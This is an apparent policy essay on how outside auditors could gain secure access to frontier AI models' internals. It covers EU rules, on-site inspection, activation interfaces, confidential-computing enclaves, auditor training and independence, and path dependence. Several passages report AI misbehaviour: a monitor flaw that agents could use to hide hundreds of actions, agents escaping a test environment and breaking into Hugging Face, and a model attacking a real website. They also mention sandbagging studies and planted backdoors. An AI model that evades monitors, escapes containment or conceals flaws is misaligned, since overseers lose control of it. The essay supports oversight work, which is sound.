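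Finding experts can add time. The European Commission made the rules for its scientific panel in March 2025 but appointed the members 15 months later, in June 2026. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel was still working out the scope of its first work on evaluations in November 2026. An early demand for access can shorten this stage if it includes funding and a timetable for recruitment, which a legal right alone does not provide.

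Litigation is the least predictable step, and nobody can yet say how long it will take in the EU. A court challenge does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, but judges can order a suspension. Securing the right early lets the first dispute happen while little depends on the outcome. The litigation would be no faster, but the courts may have settled what "appropriate" access means before auditors have a reliable method that requires it.

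The same reasoning favours an early first use. The AI Office could learn a lot from evaluating an ordinary model with today's tools, such as further training to recover hidden abilities. But Article 92 allows evaluations only when a company's information is insufficient or when there is a systemic risk to investigate. An early evaluation would need to meet one of those conditions or have the company's agreement.

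### Could an emergency law be faster?

Legislatures can act quickly after a disaster. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which overhauled the auditing of public companies, within eight months of the energy company Enron's bankruptcy. If a right of access would follow a serious AI accident just as quickly, there would be less reason to spend years campaigning for it now.

Events in 2026 are some evidence against relying on this. Four months after the Hugging Face break-in, Goyal and colleagues still described auditors' authority as unresolved. But nobody died in the break-in, so it is weak evidence of how lawmakers would react to something worse.

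Even after a fast vote, the later steps would remain. The Commission had its power in place within weeks of the break-in, but in December it was still reading replies to its questions. For urgent cases, the EU's July rules let the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings, if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage. Such an order could stop a dangerous model without giving anyone the means to find out what is wrong with it.

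Lawmakers in an emergency also tend to use whatever text is ready. If that text only requires companies to publish safety plans, the emergency law will probably do the same. Supporters of access can address much of this problem by drafting an access clause in advance and testing it with lawyers and evaluators, which costs far less than running inspections. The EU's record suggests that they should draft the implementing rules at the same time, since those rules were the first to mention weights explicitly.

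## What must be built before outsiders can inspect a model securely?

A legal right to inspect a model is of little use without a safe place to exercise it. Developers object that giving outsiders access makes theft easier. Each extra person might copy something, each account gives attackers another password to steal, and each machine needs defending. The damage would also be permanent, because a company can't get stolen weights back.

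People can learn trade secrets from a model's internals without copying its weights. An auditor who reads all of a model's activations learns how many layers it has and how many values each layer passes on. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, point out that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, AI companies worry that evaluators working in their offices could take such information to rivals.

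The objection becomes more serious as models improve, because a more capable model is worth more to a thief and could do more harm. Evaluators are tempting targets too, because a break-in at one that works with many developers, as Apollo Research does, might expose several companies' secrets.

### Which kinds of access carry which risks?

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) mapped these risks for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including staff of AI companies and evaluators. Google, which has a commercial interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project.

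The framework has seven categories of risk, plus harmful use of the model as a possible outcome. It rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the access is a main route to the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps but isn't the main route. The table gives the ratings for ordinary prompting and the two kinds of access to internals.

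| Risk | What happens | Prompting | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the methods to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by planting a backdoor | Not rated | Not rated | High |
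| Safety bypass | Someone gets round the safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals sensitive material | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals an evaluator's login | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access outlasts the agreed period | Medium | Not rated | High |
| Weaponisation (outcome) | Someone uses the model to do real harm | Medium | Medium | High |

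These are expert judgements, not measured probabilities, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They cover only private evaluators and independent researchers, so they don't directly apply to the European Commission's inspectors.

The framework's "high" rating for theft is a poor reason to refuse auditors access to activations alone. It treats reading activations, reading weights and seeing the architecture as one kind of access, and the theft it describes is the direct copying of weights, which de facto white-box access doesn't allow. The rating for accidental exposure is harder to dismiss, since a careless auditor could reveal a design secret without holding the weights.

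Changing a model's internals gets the most "high" risk ratings, but it includes further training, which has the best record of today's auditing methods. Auditors can avoid much of the danger by training a separate copy that the developer later deletes, so that their changes never reach customers. The copy may lose its safeguards during training, so it needs at least as much protection as the original.

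Most of the incidents behind the framework did not involve auditors. The closest case is from 2023, when Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and they ended up on a public file-sharing network. This is a good argument against handing out copies, but weak evidence against access that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. In another case, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the company's AI data centres. Evaluators who work inside a developer could also steal such secrets, although there are far fewer evaluators than employees.

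Hurel and colleagues propose controls for each risk, such as hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically, and computing environments that export nothing. They assign every technical control to the developer. Even if campaigners win a right of access over a developer's objections, they will therefore need that developer to build much of the secure environment, and a reluctant company could delay access by building slowly. RUSI recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluations.

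### Working on the developer's premises

The simplest secure place to inspect a model is the developer's own office. Auditors bring their questions and analysis code, run the code on the developer's machines, and leave with findings that the developer has checked for secrets.

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the system that monitors the company's agents. According to CNA, both researchers had an escort and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. The researchers relied on code, documents and conversations, so a secure room can be useful before interpretability matures.

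OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside groups allow longer stays and access to more material. This material includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research is sending six people for four months and that OpenAI will supply the tools and computing power for their tests. Goodfire, which makes interpretability software, will use its own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models.

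A developer can still raise security objections after it lets auditors in. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained in an interview with Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI has a reasonable security case for withholding them, because they probably contain secrets from many projects, but they might also contain evidence that auditors wouldn't know to ask for.

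On-site work requires the developer to trust the auditors not to leave with secrets they have memorized, and the auditors to trust the developer to show them the right model and complete records. The auditors will also struggle to keep their tests secret from the developer, because it owns the computers they use, and it could train its next model to pass those tests.

Auditors working on-site can do most kinds of analysis in principle, but they may not have time for much of it. The three researchers who spent six days investigating the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Auditors in a secure room therefore need reliable software for searching and checking large amounts of material, as well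 as permission to see it.

### An interface that returns only results

Auditors can also work remotely, through an interface to the developer's servers. Some already do this without seeing internals. For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) could send prompts to two versions of the model and read the reasoning it wrote before answering. A developer could extend this kind of interface to let auditors read the model's activations too.

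Suppose an auditor has a probe that detects deception. The auditor uploads the probe and a set of prompts. The developer's servers run the model on each prompt, apply the probe to the activations as the model produces them, and return a score. The weights and the raw activations stay on the servers.

A cap on how much data the interface releases makes stealing a model much slower. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a million megabytes, so copying it at ten megabytes a day would take an auditor about 274 years. The cap also limits legitimate work. A model with 100 layers that each pass on 10,000 two-byte values produces two megabytes of activations for every word. The daily allowance would cover the full activations for five words, or 2.5 million four-byte probe scores, so auditors would have to do nearly all their analysis on the developer's side of the interface.

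A cap protects weights because they are large, but many trade secrets are small enough to fit under it, such as the number of layers in a model, which takes a single byte. A cap also gives only partial protection against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model to imitate another model's answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this through ordinary queries. A developer that also wants to protect its design has to control which measurements auditors can make and how detailed the results are.

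That control makes exploration difficult. An auditor can use the probes the interface supports, but can't look through raw activations for something nobody expected. When Anthropic's verbaliser and sparse autoencoder disagreed, the company's staff could investigate further, which an auditor limited to fixed measurements could not have done.

The auditor also has to trust that the developer ran the requested analysis on the right model. A developer that computes every score could tamper with the scores, and it sees every test the auditor submits.

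The main pieces of such an interface already exist. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe vllm-lens, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies out a model's activations as each layer runs. Anthropic must have something similar for its own research. A developer would still have to add access for outsiders, limits on what they can take away, and support for whichever methods they use.

### Confidential computing

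Confidential computing lets an auditor check what ran without taking the developer's word for it. The audit runs in an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a signing key. When an enclave starts, it computes a fingerprint of each layer of its software and signs the list. In a check called attestation, the developer and the auditor each verify the signature and compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed to use. Each side sends its data only if the signature is valid and the fingerprints match.

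*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that used an enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models. Google DeepMind (2026) announced the pilot on 27 August. AVERI, the auditing institute, ran the first test with dangerous requests that no model had ever processed. The procedure had four main steps.

1. Google sends the weights and the code that runs the model to the enclave, and AVERI sends its prompts and evaluation code.
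2. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can hide parts of its own, provided that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
3. The enclave runs the evaluation once both sides have approved it.
4. The results go to whichever side the two have agreed on. In the pilot, AVERI decrypted the model's answers and scored them.

Google never sees the prompts, and AVERI never sees the weights. This gives the auditor a clear advantage over working in the developer's office. An enclave would also let the European Commission's evaluators verify that a company had obeyed an order to switch off logging.

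The pilot lacked some of the protection in the design. Google made the model, owned the cloud and ran the services that verified the attestation. Some of the code for running the model was proprietary, and the team judged that replacing it would take too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint. An auditor who suspected Google of cheating would still have had to trust it at several points. The people reporting the pilot's success include many from Google and from OpenMined, whose software managed the evaluation.

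The pilot was also a black-box test, since AVERI sent prompts and read answers. It ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips. Trask and colleagues name large groups of linked chips as a next step.

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tested whether auditors can read activations inside an enclave. It ran GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion weights, on eight chips and used vllm-lens to copy out the activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the platform, report that confidential computing added 33% to 38% to the running time, compared with the usual 5% to 7%.

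The difference comes from how the chips receive their instructions. Normally the system records all the steps for producing one word and replays them with a single command. The tool can't copy activations during a replay, so the main processor must send hundreds of separate commands for each word, and encryption adds a small delay to many of them. In one test without encryption, turning off the replay and reading activations raised the time from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds. Adding encryption raised it to 2.168 seconds. Most of the slowdown came from the way the tool reads activations, and McCann-Sayles and Verma expect a better design to remove some of it.

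*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes combining an enclave with a limited interface. The auditor would choose from a standard set of measurements of the model's internals, the enclave would run them, and a final checkpoint would restrict what could leave. The paper describes three ways to deploy the system, which differ in how they distribute trust among the parties. It rates the underlying confidential computing as ready for production, but the interface for measuring internals still has to be built and tested.

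The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI warns in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, though the agency still considers it a significant extra layer of defence. Developers and auditors also have to trust the chip manufacturer, because nobody else can inspect the lowest layers of the chip's software. If a model's theft would be a disaster, it would be sensible to put the enclave in a guarded building rather than rely on the enclave alone.

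Enclaves are poorly suited to open-ended investigation. If both sides must approve all code before it runs, an auditor who has a new idea halfway through must wait for approval. A standard set of measurements would reduce the waiting, but only for ideas that its designers had anticipated. Keeping the auditor's work secret also makes it harder for the developer to spot theft. If Google can't read the prompts or the answers, it has to rely on limits set in advance.

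*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that publishes signed results in a public register, so that a model's users can check that they are getting the version the auditors tested. Inspecting a model in an office provides no equivalent check for users.

### When outside tests go wrong

Outside testing caused real harm in 2026, though not through theft. Models from several developers reached the systems of real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some of them run by a contractor called Irregular. OpenAI describes a case in which someone had mistakenly connected the test environment to the internet, and the model attacked a real website that it treated as part of the exercise. Irregular paused the evaluations, and Anthropic announced in August that it had temporarily halted external cyber evaluations.

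RUSI's matrix would have been little help in anticipating this, because it concentrates on people who misuse or mishandle access and mostly leaves aside models that misbehave. A test environment has to contain the model as well as keep attackers out.

These incidents are a good reason to delay tests in which a capable model attacks computer systems until someone has checked the environment, but a much weaker reason to delay access to activations. An auditor can record a model's activations while it reads a fixed set of texts, without giving it tools or an internet connection. Outsiders were also not the only ones to make such mistakes, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test environment at OpenAI.

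With no trusted facility ready, Anthropic stopped external cyber testing just after its models had shown that they could do damage, when outside evidence would have been especially valuable. A tested facility would have let some of that work continue. But a facility built in a hurry to meet a demand for access could repeat the original mistake, which is a reason to start building early and open in stages, beginning with weaker models that have no tools.

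Enclaves would help with only part of this problem. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would stop if a model altered its own software, because the software's fingerprint would no longer match. But attestation proves only that the agreed software ran, so it would still succeed if both sides approved a setup that was accidentally connected to the internet.

### How long would construction take?

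A willing developer can arrange on-site access in a few months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and the company announced signed agreements about nine weeks later, on 16 November. Nine weeks is probably close to the minimum, because OpenAI already had the offices, computers and internal tools, and it gave less access than Altman had promised.

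Building an interface to a model's activations would probably take months at a company whose own researchers already use one. It could take much longer at a company that starts from nothing or does not want to finish it.

Confidential computing has taken the longest to develop. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* traces research on secure hardware back to the 1980s, commercial products to 2004 and cloud services to about 2017. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the software used in the Gemini pilot had been in development for nearly a decade. Anyone starting now can use this existing technology, so progress since the first AI trials is a better guide to how long the remaining work will take.

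The UK's AI institute and Anthropic took part in one of those trials in 2024. The model was GPT-2, which was then five years old, and the test set had five rows. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in place. The Gemini pilot followed about two years later. If linking many chips and building the interface for internals each take about another two years, and engineers work on both at once, auditors could inspect a frontier model's activations in an enclave around the end of 2028. This is a rough guess from two data points, and a serious flaw in the chips could delay this.

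Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review now slow these evaluations more than the hardware does. An early demand could speed up both, because lawyers can draft standard contracts and independent reviewers can check common code before anyone knows which interpretability methods will work.

Developers have their own reasons to build some of what remains to be built. Anthropic has published design principles for using confidential computing to run AI models as a service, which would serve customers who want to keep their data private. Those customers don't need to read the model's activations, so the interface for reading them is the part developers are least likely to build unless auditors or regulators ask for it.

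## How long does it take to train auditors who can read model internals?

An experienced machine-learning engineer could probably become a useful auditor of model internals in about two years, and could do most of the training without access to a frontier developer. This is an estimate, because very few people have held such a job. Building an organisation takes longer. METR started in 2022 and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, according to CNBC, and it specialises in measuring what AI agents can do rather than reading their activations.

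The job draws on four kinds of expertise, and people can learn several at once. The training times below are rough guesses for someone who already builds machine-learning software.

| Expertise | Where people can learn it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research | Papers and open-weight models | One to two years |
| Engineering for very large models | Open-weight models on rented chips | Six months to a year |
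| Audit practice (evidence, independence, reporting) | Other auditing professions and practice audits | One to three years |
| Knowledge of one developer's systems | Inside that developer | Weeks to months, and it goes out of date |

No single auditor needs all four. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations hire subcontractors or form consortia to cover the expertise they lack, so an interpretability researcher could work beside someone who has audited banks.

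### What can auditors learn without a developer's help?

An interpretability researcher guesses what a model is computing, then tests the guess by training probes on the model's activations or by changing the activations. *AuditBench* and many other published experiments used open-weight models, so newcomers can download the models and repeat the work. Someone who can already program could learn to train a probe in a few weeks. Learning when to distrust one takes longer, and nobody can fully teach it yet. The auditors in the sandbagging game were professional researchers and still had trouble knowing when to trust their probes. More training would not have solved this, because researchers have not established the probes' error rates.

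The engineering is difficult because the largest models don't fit on one chip, so engineers have to split each model across several and collect activations from all of them without slowing the model too much. Pour Demain's enclave trial did this with an open-weight model, so outsiders can practise on very large models if they can pay for the chips. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a service funded by the US National Science Foundation, reduces the cost by letting researchers run experiments on large open models remotely.

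Audit practice means deciding what evidence a claim needs, recording it so that someone else can check it, and holding firm when the company disputes the wording. People can learn these skills outside AI. For example, trainee chartered accountants in England usually spend at least three years in supervised work before they qualify. AI auditors can also practise on auditing games that use open models, where the organisers know the right answer and can mark the written report as well as the verdict.

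A developer's own systems are much harder to study from outside. An auditor has to learn which logs exist, how engineers ran the training and who to ask. For a narrow task, this seems to take weeks. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The later exercise at OpenAI also took three weeks. But these people were already experts, and they were testing monitoring software rather than interpreting activations.

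Much of this knowledge comes from conversations with employees, which a company can discourage. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn of 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties, which OpenAI disputes.

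### Do the skills transfer to frontier models?

Nobody has published an experiment that compares auditors who trained on open models with auditors who trained inside a developer by giving both groups the same frontier model, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Goodfire, an interpretability company now working inside OpenAI, offers an encouraging case. According to SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), Goodfire says it found a new class of markers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a biological model built by another company, Prima Mente. If so, its researchers' skills transferred to a model that someone else had trained for a very different purpose. However, the claim comes from a funding announcement, and Prima Mente was a willing partner. Goodfire's work at OpenAI will be a more relevant test.

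However, *AuditBench* and the lie-detection experiments showed that interpretability tools often fail when the model or the kind of flaw changes. An auditor should therefore expect to recalibrate every tool on each new frontier model, which requires access to that model. The habit of checking a tool probably transfers better than the tool itself, because someone who has watched a probe fail on Llama knows what to check on a proprietary model.

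Tracing a model's behaviour back to its training is harder to practise outside AI companies. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and intermediate versions of its OLMo models, so outsiders can learn the basic method, but these models are far smaller than the leading ones. Outsiders also lack experience with companies' internal tools, so when they first use them, they don't know how far to trust them.

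Auditors therefore need access before they finish training, but not at the start. This weakens the case for early access somewhat, because a funder could pay for a year or more of training now, before anyone has the right to inspect a frontier model. Early trainees may also spend time on techniques that researchers later abandon, although their engineering and auditing skills should remain useful.

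People need some assurance of a job before they spend two years training for it, which is the stronger reason to settle access early. Under the exemption in the EU's code of practice, a shortage of auditors can suspend the duty that would have given them work. A law that sets a start date two or three years ahead, as Illinois has done for audits, gives people a reason to train and time to do it.

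Evaluators' access is now often too brief to teach them much. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra and received four. Under the standard it follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days where they used to get weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). They also often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits.

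### How many people are there, and who pays them?

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed evaluators, told NPR he estimates that the whole field of AI evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations. Most of these organisations send prompts to models and study the answers, so the number of people who can work with activations is even smaller.

METR has the clearest funding figures. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Its contributions in 2024 were $13.6 million, according to the tax filing that CNBC consulted. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay out commitments over several years. But METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that its three main lines of work could each make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, and the new commitments are more than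 four times the $15 million total.

Staff numbers have grown much more slowly. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described METR earlier in 2026 as a 30-person organisation. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reported that it had about 35 employees later in the year, and that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire for lack of talent rather than money. Hiring had also lagged behind an earlier round of funding. RAND (2024), an American research institute, announced that donors had committed about $38 million to it and METR to test frontier models, but two years later METR still had fewer than 50 staff.

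UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has given six METR researchers access close to that of employees. Teams of that size at five developers would take 30 people, more than half of METR's staff, which includes people who work on operations and policy. If each employee costs roughly $600,000 a year including computing, $71 million would pay for 50 people for a little over two years. METR can therefore afford to grow, but it can't count on donors giving that much every other year.

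Some evaluators have grown faster. CNBC reports that Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models do the work of particular industries, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. It can probably recruit from a much larger pool than an employer looking for interpretability researchers can.

Governments employ more people, but they rely partly on the same experts. The UK AI Security Institute advertised in 2025 that it had over 100 technical staff. The EU AI Office reported more than 125 staff at the time, many of them working on policy and law. METR has a contract to advise the AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI, and also receives money from the UK institute. Adding up the staff of these bodies therefore overstates how much independent expertise exists.

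The American government tried to outsource some of its model testing. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), authorised the company Scale AI to test models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale argued that governments would otherwise spend time and money building their own testing systems. Four months later Meta, whose models are among those that need testing, bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive. Outsourcing can save a government years of recruitment, but only while the contractor stays independent of the companies whose models it tests.

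### Pay and the fight for interpretability researchers

METR's salaries are high for a non-profit. Its 2026 advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offered a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and more for exceptional researchers. Business Standard reports that Business Insider found advertised salaries of up to $503,000. METR says its base salaries are competitive with those of the top AI companies.

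The remaining pay gap exists because AI companies give employees shares that can become worth far more than their salaries, and a non-profit has no shares to give. It can't let staff hold shares in the developers instead, because they would then profit from a favourable report. Barnes, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that she had sold all her shares in the company to limit any conflict with METR's work. An independent auditor will therefore usually earn less than a developer's employee of comparable skill, unless a government or a pooled fund pays the difference in cash.

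Developers may also try to buy the companies that employ these experts. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was trying to understand why its models had caused security breaches, its leaders spoke several times with Goodfire. They explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. That was over four times Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation in February, when it raised $150 million. IT之家, a Chinese technology site that summarised the report, writes that the companies reached no deal. Goodfire's managers thought it might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

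If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, outside auditors would have lost one of the few firms that specialise in reading model internals. Goodfire's researchers could no longer have audited OpenAI independently, and OpenAI's rivals would have been unlikely to give them access. Only Goodfire's commercial judgement prevented the sale, and a higher offer might change that judgement. Individual researchers also move between AI developers and outside firms. Sam Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

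These events give some support for acting early. Hiring experts back from developers is expensive, and will probably become more so if interpretability starts to work. But training more people doesn't help auditors much if developers hire most of them, so public funding would have to cover years of employment as well as the courses.

### Can auditors be independent of the companies that trained them?

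Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies they audit. METR, for example, has disclosed that it shares a building with staff from AI companies, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by frontier companies' employees. But it uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models, and has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to keep relations cordial.

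Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that these ties disqualify METR because an accountant would have to step aside if they or their managers had lived with or dated people at the audited company. Gyges adds that free computing has monetary value, that 35 people cannot keep track of a company with thousands of employees, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

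AI auditors face conflicts of interest similar to those of accountants, but accountancy's rules are harder to apply to them. Accountancy can have strict rules because a firm that has to step aside can hand the work to another. In AI evaluation, the same rules might exclude most of the people able to do the job. Disclosure is a reasonable substitute for a year or two, but it would be a poor permanent arrangement because readers of an audit can't tell how much a disclosed friendship affected it.

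Who pays the evaluators is a separate problem. *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, in Punto Informatico, reports Anthropic's position that evaluators should own no shares in the developer they assess and receive no funding from it. Yet Anthropic announced in September that it would pay Accenture for embedded evaluators. Accenture also has a commercial partnership to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. CNBC reports that Anthropic said the work was urgent, no settled system for funding evaluators existed, and money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is similar, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

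Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods, a required gap when someone moves between a developer and an auditor in either direction. American law already has a narrow version for financial audits. An accounting firm can't audit a company whose finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. In AI, a long gap would waste knowledge that goes out of date quickly. Someone who leaves OpenAI today knows its systems well, but may know much less about them in two years. If the gap applied only to audits of the former employer, that person couldn't audit old colleagues but could audit Google or Anthropic immediately.

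Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. A body modelled on the PCAOB, the board that oversees American companies' auditors, would supervise the programme and could revoke accreditation. California took a step in this direction in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two bills, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other creating a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills. The federal FRONTIER Act would create a similar role for licensed organisations.

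Accrediting people to read model internals is difficult while the methods are immature. An examiner could give candidates open-weight models with planted faults and count both misses and false alarms. This would expose incompetent candidates, but those who find planted faults may still miss natural ones. A certificate in "interpretability" could also make the tools seem more reliable than they are. It would be safer to certify people for particular tasks, such as training a model further to recover hidden abilities, because examiners can check whether the candidate recovered them.

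### Can AI tools replace scarce auditors?

AI can already do some of the engineering. Much of this work has a clear test of success, such as writing code that copies the right activations from a new model, and AI is improving fastest at tasks like these. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Engineers now need six months to a year to learn large-model work, and that time may therefore shrink.

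Judgement is harder to automate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR asked models to design new evaluations, which is close to what a lead auditor does. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One set of tests at one organisation can't settle the matter, and newer models may do better. But the results fit Greenblatt's complaint about the AI agents' analysis in the Hugging Face investigation.

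An experienced auditor can catch such errors but a trainee may not, so AI tools help most where experts already exist. The tools could also make it harder to train new experts if they take over the routine work that juniors learn from. An evaluator could guard against this by having trainees analyse a sample of transcripts themselves before seeing the AI's conclusions.

Using AI also creates a new dependence on the audited companies, which make most of the best models. If auditors run their analysis on a developer's servers, the developer may be able to see what they are looking for and can withdraw the service. An assistant built on the audited model might also share its blind spots or conceal its flaws. Auditors can reduce these risks by using a competitor's model or running an open-weight one on their own computers, though either may be less capable than the model they are auditing.

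## Do access rules harden once they are set?

Weak access rules may become harder to change each year, which social scientists study as path dependence. If so, auditors who accept them now will have more trouble getting better access later, even if interpretability methods arrive on schedule. The rules may instead just be slow to change, in which case auditors would lose those years but changing the rules would not get any harder.

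Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, notes that writers often use "path dependence" to mean little more than that history matters. He uses it for processes in which each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely, because leaving the path becomes harder. The argument for early access depends on path dependence in this narrower sense.

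### A keyboard and a model

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the best-known example. Early typewriters jammed when their type bars clashed, so the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce jams. The arms maker Remington took on his machine in 1873. By the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rival manufacturers were finding designs that avoided jams and allowed more sensible layouts. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

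David's explanation is touch typing, which spread from the late 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the beginning. Typists learned the layout most offices had, and offices bought the layout most typists knew. Each new QWERTY typist or machine therefore made the layout cheaper to use relative to its rivals. Retraining typists was also becoming more expensive and changing a machine's keys cheaper, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

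Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, had already described this kind of process mathematically. The better-known version is Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In the model, options A and B compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each adopter permanently chooses whichever option is worth more to them when they arrive. An option's value to an adopter is a starting value plus a gain for every earlier adopter of the same option.

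Suppose each adopter values their preferred option at 10 and the other at 7.5, and each earlier adoption of an option adds 1 to its value. Until one option leads by three adopters, everyone follows their own preference. If A leads by five adopters to two, someone who prefers B would get 12 from B (10 + 2) but 12.5 from A (7.5 + 5), so they choose A. That widens the lead, so every later adopter chooses A too.

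Which option takes over depends on who happens to arrive first. If neither leads, each has an even chance. A lead of one adopter gives A a two-thirds chance, and a lead of two gives it five-sixths. After nine adopters, on average, everyone who follows chooses the same option.

The winner can also be the worse option. Suppose instead that all adopters are alike, that A's payoff starts at 9 and rises by 1 with each adoption, and that B's starts at 7 and rises by 3. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone else, although from the third adopter onward each would have earned more if everyone had chosen B. Someone who wanted to establish B would have to pay adopters to choose it until its payoff exceeded A's.

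| Earlier adopters of A | What A offers the next adopter | What B offers the next adopter | Total subsidy needed to establish B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 6 | 15 | 7 | 15 |
| 12 | 21 | 7 | 40 |
| 24 | 33 | 7 | 126 |

After 12 adoptions of A, for example, the next adopter needs a subsidy of 14 to choose B, and the four after that need 11, 8, 5 and 2. A budget of 20 would persuade only one adopter, and the rest would choose A. Arthur likewise concludes that small subsidies to an option that has fallen behind do nothing, while large ones can shift the whole market.

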